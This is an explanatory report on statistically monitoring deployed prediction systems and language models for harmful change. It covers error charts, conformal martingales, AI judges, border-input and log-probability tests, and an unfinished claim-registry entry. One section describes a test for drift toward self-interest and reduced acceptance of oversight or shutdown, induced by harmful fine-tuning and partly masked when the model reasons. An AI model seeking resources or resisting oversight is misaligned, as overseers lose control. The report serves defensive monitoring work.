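The unaudited cases can still help estimate the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess their labels and the audited cases to correct the guesses. Suppose the company audits 100 of 1,000 deliveries. The system's error rate, judged by the second model's guesses, is 14% on the other 900 and 12% on the audited 100. The true rate on the audited cases is 18%, so the guesses understate it by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 14% + 6%, or 20%.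 This estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, so it keeps the false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas. A good second model also makes the estimate less variable.

Adding the guesses made the alarm modestly faster. In each experiment, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. On images with gradually increasing noise, the true error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with the labelled cases alone and at about step 760 with the guesses added, while a label-free monitor raised no alarm in the period studied. When a language model answered questions, its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530 without the guesses and about step 500 with them. Stronger second models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest. Zhang and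 colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter cap would have lengthened all these delays.

### Substitutes for the answers

If no labels arrive, the company can monitor only the system's inputs and outputs. It therefore cannot detect faults such as the closed depot, which changes neither the order details nor the predictions. Using any substitute for labels requires assuming that some changes of this kind do not occur.

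The crudest substitute is to monitor the distribution of the inputs. The company then assumes that changed inputs mean more errors, which is often false, as with the digit images.

The company can also monitor the system's confidence. Suppose its confidence averages 95% on domestic parcels and 70% on cross-border ones, and it is right that often on each. When the domestic share falls from 80% to 40%, average confidence falls from 90% to 80%, which correctly indicates that the error rate has doubled. The company has to assume that confidence stays calibrated after the change. Zhang and colleagues call such assumptions difficult to validate, because checking them requires the missing labels.

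*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes instead that only the frequencies of the labels change. For the company, this means more parcels arrive late but late parcels look the same as before. Suppose the system misses 55% of late parcels and wrongly flags 5% of punctual ones. If 10% of parcels are late, it is wrong on 10% of cases and predicts lateness for 9%. If the late share rises to 30%, it is wrong on 20% and predicts lateness for 17%. A CUSUM on the share of "late" predictions would detect this in about 218 cases to first order. A CUSUM on the errors would take about 156, but the company would have to wait for the labels.

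In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors from the inputs. They use the estimates only to separate large errors from small ones, so they don't rely on the estimates' sizes. On labelled data, they choose a cutoff for the estimates that flags as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20%. After deployment, they track the proportion of cases flagged and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance.

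They tested this cutoff on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They removed some groups from the training data, so that the first model would do badly on them, and then gradually put those groups back into the stream. The error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the flags caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. After the shift, the share of mistaken flags almost always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

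The false-alarm guarantee assumes that mistaken flags don't become a larger share of all cases after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, but larger ones are plausible. For example, if the estimator has learned to flag cross-border parcels as likely errors, and the company switches to a very reliable foreign carrier, growing foreign sales will raise an alarm even though the predictions are good. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed changes. The datasets suit the method because the added errors occurred in groups that the estimator could recognise from the inputs.

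### Conformal test martingales

A *conformal test martingale* tests whether new cases still look like the old ones, without a model of either. Each case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the number of minutes between the predicted and actual arrival. The company ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If 4 of 99 earlier scores are larger, the new case has a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, and a random draw determines the exact value. As long as the order of the cases carries no information, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

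A gambler can then bet against that uniformity. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use in *WATCH*, each p-value *p* multiplies the stake by

1 + ε(*p* − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.

Here ε is the direction of the bet. Betting on small p-values (ε = −1) multiplies the capital by about 1.46 when *p* is 0.045 and by 0.6 when *p* is 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the chance that the capital ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. No factor exceeds 1.5, so a hundredfold gain takes at least 12 cases.

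The p-values in this example need labels because the score includes the actual arrival time. A martingale built on the inputs alone needs no labels, but it detects only changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that a conformal martingale responds to any departure from the old distribution, whether or not it is harmful.

WATCH addresses this objection by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones when the inputs have shifted. If the domestic share falls from 80% to 40%, each earlier domestic case gets a weight of 0.5 and each earlier cross-border case a weight of 3. If the weights are right, the new p-values behave as if the mix had never changed. An inputs-only martingale runs alongside and starts this adjustment when it detects a shift.

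Comparing the two martingales also helps to identify the cause of an alarm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the weights adapt and there is no alarm. If they become much older than any in the training data, both martingales rise because no earlier cases resemble them. If a new microbe makes children sicker, the main martingale raises an alarm while the one on the inputs stays low, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The first versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experimental claims still stand.

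A drawback of the weights is that the main martingale raises no alarm when the delivery company's expansion abroad doubles its error rate to 20%. The weighted record already contains 20% errors, so the new rate looks normal. The table compares the monitors on this change and on the closed depot, assuming that each change doubles the error rate.

| Monitored quantity | Needs labels after deployment | Expansion abroad | Closed depot |
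|---|---|---|---|
| Errors beyond a tolerance (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Inputs | No | Alarm | No alarm |
| Confidence | No | Alarm if confidence is lower abroad | No alarm |
| Estimated errors (Amoukou and colleagues) | No | Alarm | No alarm |
| Unweighted conformal martingale on errors | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Weighted conformal martingale (Prinster and colleagues) | Yes | No alarm if the weights are right | Alarm |

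### Evidence from medicine

Surgeons' results posed the problem of a changing mix long before AI. A surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them without operating any worse. The *risk-adjusted CUSUM* therefore gives each case a weight that depends on its own expected risk *p*. To detect a doubling of the odds of a bad outcome, the weights are

ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) for a bad outcome and −ln(1 + *p*) for a good one.

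For a domestic parcel with a 5% risk of error, a wrong prediction adds 0.64 to the chart and a correct one subtracts 0.05. For a cross-border parcel with a 30% risk, the figures are 0.43 and 0.26. After the expansion abroad, the weights still average −0.038 per case, so the chart has no upward drift. Like WATCH, the chart shows whether the system is doing worse than expected *on these cases*. A company that also wants to track the total number of wrong predictions needs an unadjusted chart.

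The expected risks have to be right, and in medicine they tend to go out of date. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients correctly, but their stated probabilities drifted away from the observed frequencies. Monitoring the rankings would have missed this drift. A better score to monitor is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability, which averages zero for a calibrated model. The finding also weakens the case for using a model's confidence as a substitute for labels, because the models' calibration failed.

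Such declines can be slow. Guan and colleagues also describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models predicting in-hospital mortality remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse. A chart designed to detect an abrupt doubling of errors would respond late to such a gradual decline.

Free text is harder to monitor because no single number captures what may go wrong. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates its score with each document. Before a new document arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to pick a feature that may have become more common, such as a mention of a restaurant's atmosphere, and bets that the new document will show more of this feature than a calibration set from before the change. The running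 total is an e-detector in the limit of a large calibration set, so the ARL guarantee is only approximate for a small one. In the paper's simulations, a calibration set of 30 documents was large enough.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on restaurant reviews, raising the share that mentioned atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. It outperformed a fixed monitor aimed at atmosphere by a written description. They then tested the method on an *AI scribe*, a system that drafts notes of consultations, at the University of California, San Francisco. The data were drafts and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones, and in this test those based on a numerical representation of the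 whole text did best.

After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the drafts or delete redundant material, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved. The alarm had correctly detected a change, but a welcome one. The change was also abrupt and came at a known date, which made it easier to detect than a gradual decline. A calibration set of 30 cases is also small for some scores. It would estimate a 10% error rate with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so a hospital whose set happened to be unrepresentative could get false alarms far more often than average.

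Hospitals can also have a second AI model, called an *AI judge*, grade the notes against written criteria. Its grades are a cheap substitute for labels, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that they can be very unreliable. Judges of eight designs did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of candidate errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An update to the judge could therefore look like a sudden decline in the scribe's performance.

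Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a random sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdict, and that the hospital run a risk-adjusted CUSUM on how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. Rising disagreement can come from the judge, the scribe or a new mix of patients. To separate these causes, the hospital also has the judge re-grade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled, since a change in its grades on those notes means the judge has changed.

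They propose this method but report no results from using it. The main difficulty is likely to be detecting rare harm. Suppose the scribe omits an emergency instruction from 1% of notes and the judge never detects the omission. If the rate doubles to 2%, the first-order delay at γ = 1,000 is about 1,765 audited notes, or nearly six months at ten a day. A hospital worried about one particular omission would do better to check every note for it directly.

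Setting up an alarm on an automatic grader still requires some labelling. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with known outcomes to set the alarm threshold for a model that scores an AI agent's steps. Its procedure needs at least 59 successful tasks to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even when labels are prompt and accurate, the error rate can be misleading if the company acts on the predictions. The system in the earlier example misses 55% of late parcels and wrongly flags 5% of punctual ones, and 10% of parcels are late. In every 100 parcels, it correctly flags 4.5, wrongly flags another 4.5 and misses 5.5, which gives the usual error rate of 10%. Suppose the company starts sending flagged parcels by express, and 80% of those that would have been late arrive on time. These 3.6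 correct flags now count as errors, so the recorded error rate rises to 13.6%, even though the system is as good as before and its predictions have become more useful.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If warehouse staff leave flagged parcels until last, the wrongly flagged ones arrive late too, and the recorded error rate falls to 5.5%. The predictions appear to have improved because they caused the delays they predicted. In medicine, by contrast, a sepsis warning that leads to early treatment can count as a false alarm if the treatment works.

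One remedy is to withhold the action from a few randomly chosen flagged cases and score only those. With 100 parcels a day, nine of them flagged, withholding express delivery from 5% of the flagged ones yields less than one usable case every two days. Withholding treatment from patients is usually unacceptable. The company could instead monitor the parcels the system did not flag, since it takes no action on them. Normally about 6% of these arrive late, and a rise would mean that the system misses more late parcels or that late parcels have become more common. Monitoring only these parcels can't detect a rise in wrongly flagged ones.

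AI judges create a similar problem when a hospital uses their grades to choose between versions of a scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that this favours versions whose errors the judge overlooks, so the grades can improve while the notes get worse. They recommend testing each new version on cases that weren't used to choose it, with assessors who don't know which version wrote the notes.

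### After the alarm

The company should check the data first, because a carrier that changes its date format can suddenly make punctual parcels appear late. The company can also compare the time of the chart's last zero with the log of software updates.

If the data are sound, the company should audit a fresh random sample. The cases that raised the alarm can't confirm it, because they were already known to contain an unusual number of errors. Suppose the company audits 100 new cases and treats 16 or more errors as confirmation. A system with a 10% error rate would reach 16 about 4% of the time, while one with a 20% error rate would have fewer than 16 about 13% of the time.

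An auditor trying to find where a system makes errors may want to choose cases freely and stop when the answer is clear. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes to keep the test valid under these conditions. Suppose the system should be right on at least 80% of every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects that it falls short on cross-border parcels. In a test of 80% accuracy against 60%, the evidence starts at 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies it by 2 and each right one by 0.75. If it reaches 20, the auditor can reject the 80% standard with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. This takes about 15 cases if half the cross-border predictions are wrong. Such an audit can show that a weak group exists, but it can't estimate the average error rate, because the auditor chose cases where errors seemed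 likely.

The right repair depends on the cause. If sepsis has become more common but otherwise looks the same, recalibration is enough. When its frequency rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of sepsis rise by a factor of 2.25, so a stated risk of 30% should become 49%. A closed depot requires new training data, and a faulty update requires rolling back to the previous version. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise setting the criteria for a rollback in advance and applying them even if an AI judge's scores have improved. They also warn that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should first check that the fallback works.

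After a rollback, the company can restart the chart with the old baseline if the inputs haven't changed. A retrained model needs a new baseline from freshly labelled cases. Setting that baseline from the cases since the alarm would be a mistake if the fault is still present, because a 20% error rate would then count as normal.

Official documents, including the NIST workshop report mentioned at the start, leave most of these choices to the operator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices make modifications set out in a plan authorised in advance. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA's 2025 guidance on these plans calls for justified reference standards and test data kept separate from development, but sets no thresholds for validating AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests that manufacturers could benchmark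 modified devices again, and asks how manufacturers should evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

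## Detecting a change in a language model's behaviour

The delivery system's predictions turn out right or wrong, so the company can chart its errors directly. Suppose the company also uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their parcels. The model's replies are text, and two replies can differ in every word and still be equally good. The company has to turn each reply into a number before a detector can use it.

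### From replies to scores

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) divides detection into three steps. The operator computes a score from each completed interaction, estimates how the score behaves while the system is working properly, and applies an alarm rule to the sequence of scores. An interaction consists of the user's message and its context, the reply, and any feedback that follows. The company could score a reply by whether it gives the delivery date in the tracking record, by whether the customer asks again within a day, or by an AI judge's mark.

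Each of these scores has a weakness. The date check can't detect rudeness, repeat questions also rise when a carrier goes on strike, and a judge may miss a wrong date that sounds plausible. The company will probably need several charts, each with a higher threshold than a single chart would need.

The scores also depend on one another. Customers respond to what the model just wrote, and its next reply depends on the conversation so far, so a single misunderstanding can produce five bad scores in a row. A CUSUM that assumes the scores are independent will count that misunderstanding five times. Xie recommends looking for a change in the distribution of the next score given everything before it. The e-detectors described earlier fit this recommendation, because their guarantee concerns the expected score given the past. A simpler remedy is to use one score per conversation. Xie's article presents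 an argument but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any of this works.

### Asking the same questions again

Scores from live conversations also change when customers ask about different things. The company can avoid this problem by sending the model a fixed set of test questions at regular intervals. A shift in the answers must then come from the system or from chance. But the company learns nothing about how the model answers questions outside the set.

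In an early comparison of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as recounted in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). They also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Comparing two snapshots three months apart can show that a model changed, but not when.

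A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when the model has not changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero, which in theory makes the answers repeatable. The number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. Nicholson compared only wording, so harmless rephrasing counts as a difference, but an alarm that goes off whenever an answer changes would still be useless.

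A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and these probabilities carry more information than the words it produces. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these log probabilities. The values also vary between identical requests, partly because the provider processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the calculation.

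The method therefore compares ten earlier samples with ten new ones. It averages each token's log probability within each group, then averages the gap between the groups across tokens. Next, it repeatedly shuffles all twenty samples into two random groups and recalculates the gap. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the one between the original groups.

Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their single-letter method reached 0.915. Repeating 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, but doing so hourly would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $0.14 for the single-letter method.

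The price is based on one request an hour, so a new group takes ten hours to collect. If the company tested each new group at the 5% level, it would get about 44 false alarms a year from an unchanged model. A p-value cutoff of 0.1% would reduce this to about one.

The researchers monitored 189 live *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. The rate of likely changes varied by provider, from 2.2 a year per endpoint at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

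### Prompts on a knife edge

A later method from the same group, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It uses *border inputs*, prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the more probable token, but when two are this close, tiny numerical differences can change which one it picks. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect on a border input, but almost impossible to detect on a prompt where one first token is clearly the most probable.

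Exact ties should never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them common. The method sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. This search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. To check for a change, the method sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier answers to each prompt.

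Across altered versions of nine open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Even when a model had been adjusted on just one additional example (a single step of fine-tuning), the method's AUC was 0.87.

The false-alarm rate, which an AUC does not give, can be estimated roughly from the mechanism. Suppose an unchanged model gives the two tied tokens with equal probability. Three answers to the same prompt are then identical a quarter of the time, as they would be after a change. All five prompts look changed at once with probability (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000, so hourly checks would cause a false alarm about every six weeks. Requiring the same result at two successive checks would reduce the probability to about one in a million, if the checks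 are independent, and would delay detection by only an hour.

Chauvin and colleagues were much stricter when they monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. In one case, Together AI's public record confirms that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may have been similar replacements.

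Border inputs are poor at detecting intermittent faults. The infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, for example, affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. If 16% of requests reach a version in which the tie is broken, the favoured token appears 58% of the time instead of 50%, and fifteen answers are too few to detect that difference. The test also has to go through the same software as customers' questions. A check on the bare model would presumably have missed all three alterations to Claude Code in 2026, because they were made in the software around the model.

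### Measuring a change in disposition

A broken tie doesn't show whether the model has become worse, since a harmless change of hardware could also cause it. To find out, the company has to ask the model questions whose answers matter. Kaplan built a set of them to measure *disposition drift*, a change in tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and another 30 test its acceptance of oversight. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. Another 35 questions are harmful requests. A second language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions of the model.

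To measure the noise, Kaplan asked each of 40 model set-ups every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so any difference was due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 set-ups on self-interest, 1 on oversight and none on harmful requests. These counts are consistent with the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, although 2 out of 40 is also consistent with any rate from about 1% to 17%.

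On self-interest, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasons before answering. It is 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Adding new wordings of the same questions helps less than adding new questions, because a model tends to answer different wordings alike.

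| Method | Replies per check | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 10 of one token | One step of fine-tuning | Depends on the chosen p-value cutoff |
| Border inputs | 15 of one token | One step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 | About 1 in 1,000 checks if ties are even |
| Disposition questions | 790 full replies | 3 to 11 percentage points on self-interest | 2 in 40 comparisons on self-interest |

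Given these costs, the company could check border inputs every hour and ask the disposition questions less often, or only after an alarm.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Without reasoning, Qwen's aligned share on self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 30 points when three quarters were, and 43 points when all were. With reasoning, the same fine-tuned models showed no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90%. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, cut the drift from 21 points to 5 when three quarters of the answers were harmful.

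A company that tests only with reasoning switched on could therefore miss a large change. The change might appear when somebody lowers the reasoning setting to save money, as happened to the default setting in Claude Code. The baseline has to include the reasoning setting, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

Averaging over many tendencies can also hide a drift. In a preliminary run, the fully harmful fine-tuning lowered the overall score across seven dimensions by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. All these results come from two small open models and deliberate fine-tuning, so we don't know how well the test detects a provider's ordinary updates.

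### When the judge changes

The judge model that labels Kaplan's replies makes mistakes, but a constant error rate can't create false drift. Suppose 95% of a model's replies are aligned and the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of those, so the measured rate is 85.5%. If the true rate falls to 85%, the measured rate falls to 76.5%, which makes the drift look slightly smaller. But if the judge changes and starts to reject a fifth of the aligned replies, the measured rate falls to 76% even though the model hasn't changed.

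Such a change can happen without notice when the judge is also a commercial model. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the American retailer Target that guards against this. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance. Such judges can be sensitive to their prompts. In the paper, new instructions and a new response format, tuned for OpenAI's o3, lowered that judge's AUC against human labels from 0.871 to 0.829. The same instructions lowered GPT-5's AUC from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing.

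After every run, MOSS adds an entry to a permanent history file for each type of recommendation. The entry records the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores, the number of items scored, and the share of scores low enough to cause an alert. One check compares the latest run with the average of the past seven days and warns if the mean score has fallen by 1.5 points or the alert share has risen by 15 percentage points. It also flags a 2-point rise in the mean score, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a data error than a real gain. A second check compares the seven-day average with a thirty-day average and warns if the mean scores differ by 1 point or the alert shares differ by 10 percentage points.

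Recording the judge's identity helps when Target switches judges, but not when the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name. Then only the scores can reveal the change, and they would move in the same way if the recommendations got worse. Nesen and colleagues therefore intend the history to be used alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples, like the fixed set of notes proposed for hospital judges. Target could also run border inputs on the judge for a few dollars a year.

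The warning limits are heuristics, and Nesen and colleagues have yet to evaluate their delays and false-alarm rates. Arithmetic suggests that the limits are lax. Suppose the judge permanently becomes one point stricter. The first check issues a warning only after a fall of 1.5 points. After a week, the seven-day average has fallen by the full point and the thirty-day average by 0.23, a gap of 0.77. The gap never gets larger, so neither comparison of mean scores issues a warning, and after a month the stricter marking has become the baseline. Only a large enough rise in the alert share would reveal the change.

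### Fixed and rolling baselines

Kaplan compares each altered model with a fixed reference version, while MOSS compares each run with the recent past. A monitor with a fixed baseline detects departures from an approved state, and one with a rolling baseline detects departures from the system's recent behaviour. Both kinds of monitor first need a calibration period, and its length limits how well the operator can know the false-alarm rate.

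Suppose the company charts the average mark its chatbot receives each day and raises an alarm when that average is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean, as on a Shewhart chart. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, and the company knows their mean and standard deviation, the ARL is 370 days. In practice, the company estimates the standard deviation from the calibration period. The table gives the ARL when that estimate is one standard error too low or too high, and about a third of calibrations will produce a larger error.

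| Days of calibration | Typical error in the standard deviation | ARL if the estimate is too low | ARL if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13% | 110 days | 1,450 days |
| 100 | 7% | 190 days | 760 days |
| 300 | 4% | 250 days | 560 days |
| 1,000 | 2% | 300 days | 460 days |

After a month of calibration, the company can't tell whether to expect a false alarm every few months or every few years. Errors in the estimated mean add to the uncertainty. A short calibration period may also be unrepresentative. For example, MOSS suppresses drift alerts until its oldest record is three days old, which at four-hour intervals gives about 18 runs, possibly without a weekend. But calibrating for 1,000 days isn't practical when the provider replaces the model every few months. Collecting more scores per day, or using a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate of the spread, would help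 more than a longer calibration.

Some systems are supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five AI agents that question one another and store the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed from time to time, and the rest were permanent. Agents that couldn't replace old answers soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, roughly what guessing would give. Agents that could replace them did much better, but their behaviour kept shifting as they learned.

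To monitor the whole group, the researchers asked every agent the same questions at each step and converted the answers into numerical vectors. They used the distances between these vectors to compute a single number describing the state of the group, and set limits at two and three standard deviations around its average. When they calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, although the group was only learning. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps followed the drift, and the number stayed mostly within them.

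However, rolling limits can miss a harmful change if it is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary, but they haven't proved it. Their theorems cover only fixed and rolling limits. The proof that slow changes can escape rolling limits assumes independent scores with a stable distribution, which their simulation doesn't produce. They also computed the group's state from the complete record, including later steps, so a live monitor would first have to fix its scale from past data.

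An operator can often use a fixed baseline for some behaviour and a rolling one for the rest. In this simulation, learning should never alter the answers to the 40 permanent questions, so those could have a fixed baseline and the ten changing questions a rolling one. If the permanent behaviour has to change, for example after an approved update, someone can review the new behaviour and then set a new fixed baseline. This takes more work than a rolling window, but a fault can become part of the baseline only if a reviewer overlooks it.

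### Conversations that decline from the start

Fixed and rolling baselines both assume that the system was sound at some point. In a long conversation, it may never be sound for long enough to measure. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, examined whether an operator could notice a conversation going wrong without knowing the correct answers. Three of the paper's scores can be computed without them. *Consistency* measures whether repeated samples of a reply reach the same answer, *coherence* measures whether successive steps of the reasoning avoid contradiction, and *stability* measures how similar the repeated samples are.

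The first experiment used 48 mathematics problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Three models worked through them twice, once with their own earlier replies in the conversation and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered the final success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, but that drop could be due to chance. None of the three scores predicted which problems would fail, although consistency could be measured on only 29 of the 48.

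Şenol then joined the finished sessions into streams that switched partway from conversations without the model's replies to conversations with them. Five kinds of detector, including the CUSUM and the EWMA, monitored these streams, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of streams without a change. No configuration detected more than 6.7% of the changes, barely above the false-alarm rate. One reason is that some scores moved in the wrong direction. For GPT-4o-mini, coherence and stability both rose after the switch while accuracy fell. Both scores can be high when a model is wrong, because it can repeat the same wrong answer and give coherent arguments for it.

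In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations of 100 turns. The model had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn had one exact answer. The difficulty of the questions stayed the same in 12 of the conversations and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18.

With the full conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in conversations where the questions never got harder, so accuracy was also declining in the conversations meant to supply the baseline. Meanwhile, GPT-4o-mini's stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%, and the other scores detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

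To remove this background decline, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a summary of the current state, which a separate program computed exactly. Accuracy over the whole conversation was then 52 to 59 percentage points higher, and it followed the scheduled changes in difficulty. Detection improved much less. With rules chosen on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to the other two models, a CUSUM on accuracy found 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. This was partly because the monitor was designed so that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

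After seeing these results, Şenol tried a CUSUM on accuracy that compared each turn with the first 30. It found 13 of 18 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama and 15 with Gemma, but raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations. It also requires the correct answers, which a company running a chatbot doesn't have. The same chart on coherence doesn't require them, but it found only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 changes, usually later than the chart on accuracy.

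Averaging accuracy over six conversations at the same turn helped more. A CUSUM on this average detected all three kinds of scheduled change, which were drops of 10 to 30 percentage points, with both Llama and Gemma. Şenol's simulations, which start from an accuracy of 80%, explain the improvement. Detecting a drop within 33 turns four times out of five requires a drop of about 50 points with one conversation, 20 with six and 10 with eighteen.

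A company with many customers could use this by comparing replies at turn 20 of this week's conversations with replies at turn 20 in earlier weeks, which would give it a baseline even if every conversation declines. But the baseline would include the usual decline, which would never cause an alarm, so the company would need an ordinary evaluation to find it. Keeping the task's state in a separate, verified record, as Şenol recommends, would help the customers more than any detector. The models in the study are small or old by now, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test the stronger Gemma 4 31B, so current systems may not decline by the same amount.

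The false-alarm rate of the combined chart is still almost unknown. Şenol had only two unchanged groups of six conversations for each model, and one of the four groups for Llama and Gemma raised an alarm. Even two groups with no alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the company would need 59 unchanged groups (354 conversations) with no alarms.

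## How claim registries record and update predictions

The company can score a chatbot's reply within a day, but claims from an AI agent that does research can take much longer to settle. The agent may call a claim 35% likely in June and revise that estimate twice before the claim is settled in July. A detector can monitor such claims only if a claim registry has recorded each claim, the probability the agent gave it at each point, and the outcome.

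A claim registry needs features of two older practices, the fixed plan of preregistration and the changing probabilities of public forecasting. Scientists who preregister a study file their hypothesis, measurements and planned analysis in a dated record before they see the data, so they can't later present a chance finding as the one they were looking for. Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus give each question a closing date and written criteria for settling it, and keep a history of the forecasts.

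### What an entry needs

Suppose the delivery company has a research agent that looks for causes of wrong predictions. On 3 June, two days after an update to the delivery system, the agent suspects that predictions for business customers have got worse. Its entry could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-031 |
| Statement | Since the update of 1 June, the system gets 20% of domestic business orders wrong instead of 10% |
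| Scope | Domestic business orders predicted by the updated model |
| Probability | 0.35 |
| Date and author | 3 June; research agent, model version 2.4 |
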